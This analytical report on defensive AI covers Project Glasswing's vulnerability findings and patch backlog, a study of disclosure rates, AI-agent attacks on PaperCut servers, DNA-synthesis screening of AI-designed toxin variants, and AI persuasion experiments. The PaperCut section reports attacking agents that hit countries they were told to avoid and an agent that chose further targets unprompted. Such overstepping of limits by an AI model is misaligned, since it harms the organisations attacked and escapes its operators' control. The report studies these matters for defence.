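Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic was one of twelve launch partners. The others were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. They could use the model only for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also received access.

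Anthropic said in May that it kept the model from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. A general release could have made it much cheaper for almost anyone to attack flawed software. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not take part because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

Independent tests support Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London collects the results in a study of the programme, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). In ExploitBench, a US government body tests how well models can turn known flaws into working attacks in a controlled setting. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos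 Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

Anthropic extended the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the original group had mostly lacked. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. On 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded scheme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

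### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in the partners' own software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. The table shows how far these 6,202 have moved through the repair process.

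| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

The 530 include some unchecked reports that maintainers had asked to receive directly. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic concluded that checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress on security.

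In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) said of the flaws, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that "almost none of them has been patched". He wrote that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

Schneier's complaint about patches was correct, although many of the reports were less than 90 days old. The disclosure convention justified keeping individual flaws secret while attackers could still use them, but Anthropic could still have published a count for each partner. Without those counts, outsiders could not check the figure of 10,000. Schneier's claim about other models looks weaker. ExploitBench does not settle the matter because it measures attacks rather than the discovery of flaws, but Anthropic reports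 that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Later figures show more patches and a much larger backlog. The May numbers below cover flaws of every severity and come from a mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November numbers come from the dashboard itself, where Anthropic tracks its reports to open-source projects.

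| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number still open roughly tripled. Some of the flaws counted as open may have patches that Anthropic has not noticed.

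VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counts far fewer fixes than the 629 patches Anthropic reports. It found 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public records in September and 217 in November, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in between, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings, but most of these had not yet been reported to a maintainer, so the ratio is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the public records also cover only open-source software, so they omit repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products.

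*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner that Anthropic introduced in October to speed up reporting. It sends findings to open-source projects that opt in, without a human checking them first. This saves Anthropic time but creates work for the maintainers. VulnCheck reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe real vulnerabilities.

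Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Anthropic said in May that business customers had used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), the company has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. That would warn users sooner, but volunteers who cannot write a patch within 90 days would probably miss the shorter deadline too.

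### Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access

Firms might have found many of the flaws without the model, so counting flaws does not measure what it contributed. Mosk instead compared firms that had access to the model with firms that did not. He used 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all from the international catalogue that gives each flaw a standard number. He added 720 that appeared only in China's national database. He assigned each flaw to the firm whose product it affected and checked two lists of known attacks to see whether anyone had exploited it.

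The firms with access were the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and many makers of routers and cameras. These firms could use Chinese AI models but could not obtain Mythos Preview at any point. He also made a comparison that added nine Russian firms, but they contributed only ten flaws, so the result depends almost entirely on the Chinese firms. A separate comparison used 26 large firms from other countries and ended in May, because some of them may have gained access in June.

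The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. If disclosures rose by 20% at Chinese firms and by 140% at firms with access, the second group would have doubled relative to the first, since 2.4 divided by 1.2 is 2. Mosk estimated this equation for October 2025 to September 2026:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, and "access" is 1 if the firm had the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for permanent differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect for changes that affect every firm. Mosk estimated β at 0.784, so access was associated with an increase of about 120% in disclosed flaws (e^0.784 is about 2.2). Firms with access had disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month before the launch, so the increase is about 36 more a month per firm.

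| Comparison | Estimated increase in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All Chinese firms | 120% |
| Only the 27 best-known Chinese firms | 90% |
| All Chinese firms, with a separate allowance for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February | 63% |
| Large firms outside China, to May 2026 | 40% |
| All Chinese firms, with a pretend launch a year earlier | None detectable |

Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and disclosures of flaws that require an understanding of a program's purpose roughly doubled. The typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not just publishing an old backlog.

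Mosk also found no sign that repairs slowed. For 658 flaws that an independent programme had reported to software makers, the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the firms with access. Makers of Linux systems still took a median of one day to pass patches on to users. But these records include only flaws that somebody eventually fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. A large backlog of unrepaired flaws could therefore exist without affecting his results.

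Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws to companies, shifted toward other companies' software. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' software later reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in software from other firms outside China. Other companies may therefore have benefited indirectly. Mosk notes that part of the decline may continue an earlier trend.

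### What the comparison can establish

The study is good evidence that the firms in Project Glasswing began to disclose many more flaws than similar firms outside it. The timing fits, because the increase began in March, when partners were already testing the model. The study also found no effect from a pretend launch, which makes a coincidence less likely.

Mythos Preview's share of the increase is harder to determine. Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software companies, which have big security teams and could act on what they found. The companies also received usage credits and shared advice. Even the 63% estimate, which allows for an earlier public model, measures the effect of the whole programme rather than Mythos Preview alone.

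Another reason for caution is that the firms' own teams account for only about a third of the total rise in flaws found. Those teams found about 4 flaws per firm each month before access and 32 afterwards, which fits Mosk's explanation well. But reports from outsiders about the same firms tripled, from 18 a month to 54. Some of these may have come from other Glasswing partners, though reports from individual researchers without a stated employer also tripled, and independent researchers had no access to the model. Better public models and the publicity around the programme probably explain part of the increase.

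Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison because China requires them to report flaws to a government ministry within two days and limits what they can share abroad. Mosk found no sign that disclosure became stricter around the launch, but flaws that the authorities kept entirely secret would not appear in any public database.

The comparison with large firms outside China avoids this problem and gives a much smaller estimate, 40%. But it covers only the first two months, when the estimates against Chinese firms were also modest, at about 27% and 68%. Some of the comparison firms may also have had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's May update describes how Cloudflare used it to find 2,000 bugs, yet Mosk counts Cloudflare among the firms without it. Cloudflare alone publishes too few flaws to change the result much, but the 40 or so unnamed organisations could include other comparison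 firms. The true effect in those months may therefore be larger than 40%.

### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Disclosing more flaws could help attackers, so Mosk also measured how many of the disclosed flaws attackers exploited. The table shows the share of flaws exploited at the firms with access and the estimated change after the launch, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Compared with | Share before launch | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
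|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | Chinese firms | 1.4% | −0.9 | Yes |
| | Large firms outside China | 1.6% | −0.6 | No |
| Exploited within three months | Chinese firms | 1.7% | −0.8 | No |
| | Large firms outside China | 1.9% | −1.2 | Yes |
| Already exploited when disclosed | Chinese firms | 1.2% | −0.8 | Yes |
| | Large firms outside China | 1.4% | −0.9 | Yes |

The share of flaws exploited within a month at the firms with access fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. Every estimate shows a decline, but Mosk calls it suggestive rather than established because only 13 firms had access. The comparison with Chinese firms is especially fragile because researchers usually detect attacks on Chinese products months after a flaw becomes public. As a result, only eight Chinese flaws counted as exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the firms with access.

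Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the 13 firms' newly disclosed flaws a month within three months of disclosure. The exploited share fell from 1.9% to 1.0% because the firms' total disclosures rose from about 340 a month before the launch to about 675 a month in April and May. Despite the lower share, the firms' customers may have been attacked just as often as before. Mosk can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

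The result is still encouraging because attackers apparently ignored the additional flaws, even though they looked as dangerous as earlier ones. But it does not yet show that Project Glasswing prevented attacks. If defenders were removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of flaws already under attack when disclosed should eventually fall. Mosk found no decline, but attackers had probably prepared most of that period's attacks before the launch.

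He suggests that attackers have limited time and choose the flaws that gain them the most. In that case, the extra flaws are harmless only while attacks need skilled labour. An attacker with hundreds of AI agents could exploit many more of these flaws on computers whose owners have not installed the patches.

### The attack on PaperCut servers

In late August, one attacker used hundreds of AI agents to target PaperCut, software that schools, libraries and offices use to manage printing. Its maker released emergency patches on 27 August for flaws that, according to SC Media, attackers were already exploiting. Four days later, another attacker began using AI to develop a new attack on unpatched servers.

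GreyNoise, a company that uses a worldwide network of sensors to watch for attacks, followed the campaign. The attacker broke into the first real victim's server less than four hours after starting work. The next day, the agents entered the systems of 11 organisations in 26 seconds. In total, they reached at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools and other educational institutions, probably because so many such institutions use PaperCut.

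The attacker did not need a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The agents ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for cheap open-weight models, inside Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents. They used none of OpenAI's own models, so the safeguards that American companies build into their models did not apply. Restricting access to the best model could not have prevented this campaign or another that security researchers had described in July, which also relied on a DeepSeek model. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the operator of the July campaign sent one instruction and the agent chose further targets without being told to.

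GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of a network at only 12 organisations, so the damage was smaller than the number of victims suggests. But the attacker had not yet tried to go further at many of the other organisations, so the low figure does not show that their defences worked. An ordinary web firewall did stop one attempted break-in, and GreyNoise concludes that standard precautions still help. The agents also attacked organisations in some of the 28 countries that the attacker had told them to avoid, which suggests that misalignment can be a problem for criminals too.

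PaperCut's maker had already released a patch when this campaign began, so better tools for finding flaws would not have helped the victims, who needed to install the patch within four days. Mosk's data on repairs cover when companies released patches but not when customers installed them, which he could not see.

### Less time to install patches

Defenders have less time to fix a flaw before attackers exploit it. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) cites an estimate from the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, that the average time from disclosure of a flaw to its first known exploitation fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026. This is consistent with Mosk's finding that the number of exploited flaws stayed the same, because the average covers only exploited flaws and can fall when attackers act sooner, even if the number does not rise. The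 tracker's forecast of one minute for 2027 deserves less weight because it is an extrapolation.

Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, concludes that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI". He told a conference in November that they should assume some attacks will succeed and limit the damage in advance, for example by giving each program and AI agent only the permissions it needs. He described an attack in September on a Dutch institute that reports software flaws. The institute detected the attack after 19 minutes, but the early detection had little value because people took another 19 hours to begin responding and nine more to contain the intruder.

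O'Brien's advice also protects against undiscovered flaws, and an organisation can follow it without access to a restricted model. It is a form of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But a school with no one to install an urgent patch may also have no one to redesign its network.

### The outages of November 2026

In October, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Attackers tried to exploit one of them 19 minutes after it became public, and Amazon had detected an attempt four days earlier. Organisations therefore had good reason to install the patches immediately, even though installing patches in a hurry has its own risks.

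Several large outages occurred the following month. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports failures at Microsoft on 11 November, the Federal Aviation Administration on 13 November, JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November. The aviation failure stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours.

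The NSA's outage is the only one with a reported connection to flaws that AI found. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted properly after staff patched them in response to the PHP alert, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network had failed during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both statements could be true, since maintenance often includes installing patches.

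The other outages are weak evidence that defensive AI causes disruption. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of underinvestment and outdated technology.

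The number of patches is growing, however, and any of them could contain a mistake. In November, Microsoft fixed 1,235 flaws in its monthly update, a record. Suppose, for illustration, that one patch in 10,000 broke something important. An organisation that installed 100 patches a month would then have about a 1% chance of such a failure each month, and one that installed 1,235 would have about a 12% chance. Less time for testing would also raise the failure rate. Former security officials gave a similar warning in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Hale (2026) reports in *'You do increase the risk of something going wrong'* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said people should prepare for mass outages to become normal.

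An organisation can reduce this risk by installing a patch on a few computers first and keeping a way to undo it. It can also block access to the flawed part of a system while it tests the patch. These precautions need spare equipment and staff, which large companies are more likely to have.

### Who was protected, and for how long

The main beneficiaries so far are the firms in Project Glasswing and the customers who install their updates promptly. Because these firms make widely used operating systems, browsers and network equipment, those customers could include a large part of the world's computer users. The firms and these customers have fewer undiscovered flaws in their software, but nobody has yet shown that they suffer fewer attacks.

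Users of open-source software have gained less, because most of the flaws that Anthropic reported still have no known patch. Users of Chinese products gained little directly, even outside China, because the makers could not use the model. IT Brew quotes a researcher who called the benefit for organisations with fewer resources a "huge, open question". The PaperCut campaign suggests that an organisation can remain defenceless even when a patch is available, because nobody has installed it.

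Anthropic never expected the head start to last, and in June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. With that lag, they could have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so the lag may be longer in this case, but it would still be months rather than years.

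Repairs made during that time will outlast it, because a flaw that a company has removed stays removed on patched computers, whatever model an attacker later obtains. Many partners also use Mythos Preview to check new code before they release it, which prevents flaws from reaching customers. If every software maker did this routinely, defenders could keep an advantage even against attackers with equally good models, because they would search the code first. Old programs that nobody maintains would remain exposed.

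## Defensive AI against biological threats

The sceptic in Bengio's FAQ argues that AI will help people defend themselves against criminals and rogue AIs. Bengio agrees, and the first defence he lists is detecting pathogens. An engineered pathogen is one of the few weapons a small group might use to kill millions of people. Bengio also notes that individuals can now order new proteins and microbes from companies, and that even a biologist would struggle to tell whether some of them could be used as weapons.

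He thinks defence against rogue AI will probably require safe and aligned AI first. But he considers existing specialised systems already safe, though not always fair or accurate, and much of the AI in this field is specialised. A program that detects unusual viruses in sewage does not make plans that it could conceal, so it does not need the kind of assurance that Scientist AI is meant to provide.

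Defenders have several chances to stop a man-made epidemic. A company can refuse to supply the DNA needed to make the pathogen. If that fails, health workers can notice the outbreak early and identify the pathogen, and scientists can design a vaccine or treatment. Factories then have to produce it, and clinics have to give it to people. AI helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

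### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom-made DNA online, mostly for ordinary research. Before filling an order, many suppliers screen it with software that looks for similarities to the DNA of dangerous pathogens and to toxin genes. Staff examine any match and check who the customer is.

AI tools for designing proteins exposed a weakness in this software. They can propose a protein whose sequence differs from a known toxin's but which might have the same effect, and software that looks for similar sequences can miss it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) measured the problem and helped repair it, as they report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary by one of the researchers, the team worked with four commercial DNA companies.

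Thousands of AI-altered versions of dangerous proteins initially passed through screening software undetected. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that Jacob Beal, one of the researchers, entered 10,000 versions of a toxin into his own team's software, which caught almost none of them. After the developers updated their tools, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication.

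The 97% is a share of test sequences, not the chance of stopping an attack, and it covers only the sequences that the researchers considered most dangerous. But every design was a computer prediction, so some that the software missed might be harmless. A person who obtained the DNA would still need the skill and equipment to make a weapon from it.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that in a later, harder test, two of four updated tools reliably detected the altered sequences without further changes, and the other two did better after an upgrade. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who worked on the first study, still calls for new screening methods. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says a significant challenge will be predicting which newly invented proteins could cause harm, including those created by accident.

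One proposal is for AI tools to label the biological designs they create. Google DeepMind has built a trial version, SynthID Bio, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a watermark for proteins that does not degrade their function. A company that makes DNA to order could use it to pick out AI-designed orders for closer inspection. But the watermark does not show whether a design is dangerous, and it helps only if the developers of design tools adopt it.

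Screening orders still requires human judgement, even with faster software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies receive a million orders a year, 10 of them dangerous, and that the software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to clear about 10,000 false alarms to find the 10 dangerous orders. Better AI could reduce the false alarms, but someone would still have to contact the customer's laboratory and decide whether its explanation makes sense.

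### The legal duty to screen

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that covers part of the US market for synthetic DNA. Organisations that receive federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

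The policy will not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not bind privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a future president could change the policy. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy says NIST's budget for the work is also uncertain. He is quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*.

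Two bills before Congress could extend the duty to other buyers. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter in favor of it signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies. DNA companies that screen have a commercial reason to want the law, because they now compete with firms that avoid the expense. One of the bills, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a wider system.

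Britain does not legally require screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the government's technology department (DSIT), sets out what it expects of suppliers and buyers. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August ministers were considering legislation, possibly by amending existing laws.

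The European Union has no common duty in force either. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines. It would also create an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models in biology. The proposal covers much more than security, which may slow it down. In June, ministers were split over longer monopolies for drug makers, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026).

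Outside the United States, screening rules range from binding to non-existent. An international standard for screening has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may still lead foreign suppliers to start screening, to keep their access to American customers.

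*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate buyers could still get DNA cheaply and easily.

### Spotting an outbreak and identifying the pathogen

Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, an outbreak quadruples in ten days. A system that gives health workers ten days' extra warning therefore leaves them with a quarter as many cases, provided they act at once.

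Sewage testing can detect an infection before patients reach a hospital. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage although doctors had found no case of paralysis there, and the health service offered extra vaccine doses to children aged one to nine. AI can help by detecting a small rise in a virus across many sampling sites, or by sorting millions of fragments of genetic material to find an unexpected one. It cannot detect an infection in sewage before the infected person sheds the virus, or warn a city that takes no samples.

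COVID-19 allows an early comparison of AI and human experts in detecting outbreaks. ProMED, an email service run by human experts, carried news of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan on the night of 30 December 2019. Software from the Canadian company BlueDot picked up reports of it the next day, and the company warned its customers days before the World Health Organization made a public announcement. Both relied on doctors in Wuhan who had already noticed the unusual cases, and neither warning stopped the pandemic. A fair test of newer systems would therefore compare their alerts with those of human experts who see the same data, and would also count false alarms.

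False alarms can make a very accurate system hard to use. Suppose a country monitors 1,000 sites, and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day. The country would get about one false alarm a day. If a dangerous new outbreak occurred once in ten years, officials would investigate about 3,650 false alarms for each real outbreak, and they might stop paying attention.

Funding and organisation matter at least as much as software. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in American monitoring, and considers who should fund and govern a continuous monitoring system. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes further, calling the American system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

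Once doctors have a sample, identifying the pathogen can be quick. Machines read its genome, software compares the genome with those of known species, and AI can predict the shapes of the pathogen's proteins in hours, where laboratory work might take months. But a genome does not reliably show how many patients will die or whether people spread the disease before they feel ill. Doctors learn that by following patients for as long as the illness lasts.

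### From a vaccine design to a vaccinated population

Design was already the fastest step in developing COVID-19 vaccines, yet it is the step AI is most often credited with speeding up. The table gives the timeline for Moderna's vaccine, starting on the day scientists published the virus's genome.

| Event | Date in 2020 | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the genome | 11 January | 0 |
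| Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design | 13 January | 2 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 65 |
| Final large trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
| US regulator authorises emergency use | 18 December | 342 |

If AI had produced the vaccine design instantly, it would have saved two days out of 342. Testing took most of the rest. Researchers have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond, for side effects to appear, and for enough people in the unvaccinated group to catch the disease. AI can help them choose trial sites and analyse results, but it does not speed up the immune response.

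The design took two days only because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which protein to target. With a less familiar pathogen, AI could save much more time. Researchers have known HIV's genome since the 1980s and still have no vaccine. AI could also save months in more ordinary cases if it reduced the number of designs that fail in trials.

AI can also speed up the search for treatments, but patients still have to wait for clinical evidence. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used AI to search for existing drugs that might help COVID-19 patients, and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The US regulator authorised its emergency use with another drug that November, after a clinical trial. A new drug would have taken longer, because it would also have needed safety tests that baricitinib had already passed.

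The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes structural barriers to scaling up the production of vaccines and other medical defences in Europe, and wants the Biotech Act to create a network of manufacturing sites. AI can help run a factory more efficiently, but a government that waits for an epidemic before building one will probably get it too late. Even after vaccines are made, they may not reach the people who need them. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

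### Repairing software and protecting bodies

The repair to DNA screening was a software update, so copying it cost almost nothing, but vaccine doses have to be manufactured for every person. If factories could make a billion doses a month, two doses each for eight billion people would take 16 months.

Vaccines are also harder to test than software patches. Regulators rightly demand more evidence before a vaccine's release because nobody can remove it from a patient, whereas a company can often undo a faulty patch. A company can also install a patch on all its employees' computers overnight, but a health service usually has to persuade people to be vaccinated one at a time. Some will refuse, especially if they distrust the government or the manufacturer. An AI-written leaflet might explain the vaccine well without reducing that distrust.

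Defenders in biology have one advantage, which is time. An infection has to pass from person to person, so even a fast epidemic takes weeks to cross the world, whereas the agents in the PaperCut campaign spread in seconds. Health authorities can use those weeks to trace contacts and ask people to stay at home, but isolation is expensive and people cannot keep it up for long.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on the stage of the threat. AI may help screening software keep up with AI-designed threats, since both can improve at the speed of software. It helps defenders much less after an outbreak begins, when the slowest work is physical. The same research can also help attackers. The Star reports that scientists recently used AI to create new kinds of viruses, which could lead to medical advances but also risks accident or misuse. A model that speeds up biology in general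 could therefore shorten an attacker's preparations by months but the defenders' response by only days.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people should give at least as much attention to how AI can expand the solutions as to how it threatens biosecurity. But better design tools will achieve little without trial networks that are ready to start, spare factory capacity and stocks of protective equipment. These take time to build, which is a reason to fund them before an emergency. Masks and clean indoor air can work even before anyone has identified the pathogen.

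### Preparation for natural epidemics

Most of this spending would be worthwhile even if nobody ever made a biological weapon, so people who favor resilience and people who fear rogue AI can both support it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also cites, considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more resources for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defenses against future pandemics, natural or man-made. A sewage-monitoring network that looks for an engineered virus can also track influenza every winter, which keeps its staff in practice.

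Monitoring, vaccines and hospitals reduce both everyday and catastrophic harm, but DNA screening reduces only catastrophic harm, because it does nothing to stop a virus that jumps from an animal to a person. Screening is still worth having, since it is cheap compared with a vaccine campaign and can stop an epidemic before anyone falls ill.

Epidemic preparation protects against both seasonal illness and mass death, which supports Bengio's claim that the same investment can reduce everyday and catastrophic harm. But AI does not cause ordinary influenza, so this example does not show whether biased software and engineered pandemics have much in common. Health ministries already have reasons to pay for most of these defences, so they may matter more here than any AI regulator.

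## AI tools for public debate, elections and human rights

Bengio wants defensive AI to protect institutions as well as computers and people's health. If he is right that democracy and human rights make an AI catastrophe less likely, tools that improve public debate or help courts punish war crimes would also help prevent one.

### Democracy as protection against catastrophe

In his essay, Bengio criticizes authoritarian governments for their overconfidence in one view of events and their concern with keeping power. Elections, courts and a free press can correct both faults, because people who notice a danger can say so and others can force the government to respond.

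History gives this some support. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones because admitting failure was dangerous. The government kept collecting and exporting grain while tens of millions of people starved. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Before the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, Soviet engineers had learned from tests at another plant that an emergency shutdown could briefly raise the power of this type of reactor, but the Chernobyl operators who triggered the shutdown did not know this.

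Democratic governments also act on false beliefs, especially in secret. The United States built the first atomic bombs without telling most of Congress, in a race against a German programme that had already stalled. Most leading AI companies are American, and voters did not know about the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Bengio concedes that democracies can also be slow. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act and then postponed its rules for software used in hiring.

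In *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era*, a Journal of Democracy essay collection, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue that autocracies have an advantage in AI because they can gather valuable data from democracies, while democracies take in data distorted by repression. If they are right, democracies could be safer and still lose influence over how the world uses AI. On this evidence, democracy lowers the risk where people can challenge a decision, but lowers it much less where a company or a secret programme makes the decision.

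Bengio's comparison of democracy to Bayesian reasoning also depends on people not all making the same mistake. Suppose each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right about some danger. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if they judge independently, but only 60% of the time if they all take their opinion from one equally accurate chatbot. An AI system that pushed many people's opinions in the same direction would therefore weaken the safeguard he relies on.

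### AI against expert persuaders

AI can now change opinions better than skilled people can, at least in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

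The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for everyone except the randomly chosen workers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
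|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

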